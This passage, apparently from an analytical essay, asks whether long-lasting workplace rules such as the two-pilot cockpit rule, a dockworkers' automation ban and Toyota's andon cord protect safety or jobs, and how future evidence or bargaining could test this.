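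All five explanations remain hypotheses. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and three lasting cases can't separate them, especially when the cases were chosen because they lasted. EASA's decision is due and the dock contract expires in 2030, which will provide a modest test. If the burden of proof protects the cockpit rule, the rule should survive until there is good evidence for a smaller crew, even if pilots' unions grow weaker. If leverage protects the dock contract, the ban on full automation should weaken once shippers can easily send their cargo elsewhere.

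### Does a lasting rule protect safety or jobs?

A rule may last simply because it protects jobs, and the dock contract is the clearest example. It forbids moving crane operators from cabs high above the ship to an office, even though the move could make the work safer. Since 1960 shipping companies have also paid the union's members royalties on containers, which need far fewer dockworkers than loose cargo. The royalties make up for lost work and have little to do with preventing accidents.

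Protecting people's livelihoods is a legitimate aim, but a rule that does so may do nothing for safety. Pilots gain from the two-pilot rule too, but researchers who weren't working for a pilots' union also found that nobody could show that one pilot would be as safe as two. Toyota's cord doesn't guarantee anyone a job. The labour writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter even argued in *Choosing Sides* (1988) that managers used its signals to find out how far they could cut staff or speed up the line before workers fell behind.

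The rules differ in whether safety evidence could end them. The flight engineer's job disappeared after two-pilot jets had built up a good record, and EASA has said what kind of data it would need before considering a smaller crew. The dock contract bans full automation until 2030, however safe an automated terminal turns out to be, and after that the ban's future depends on bargaining.
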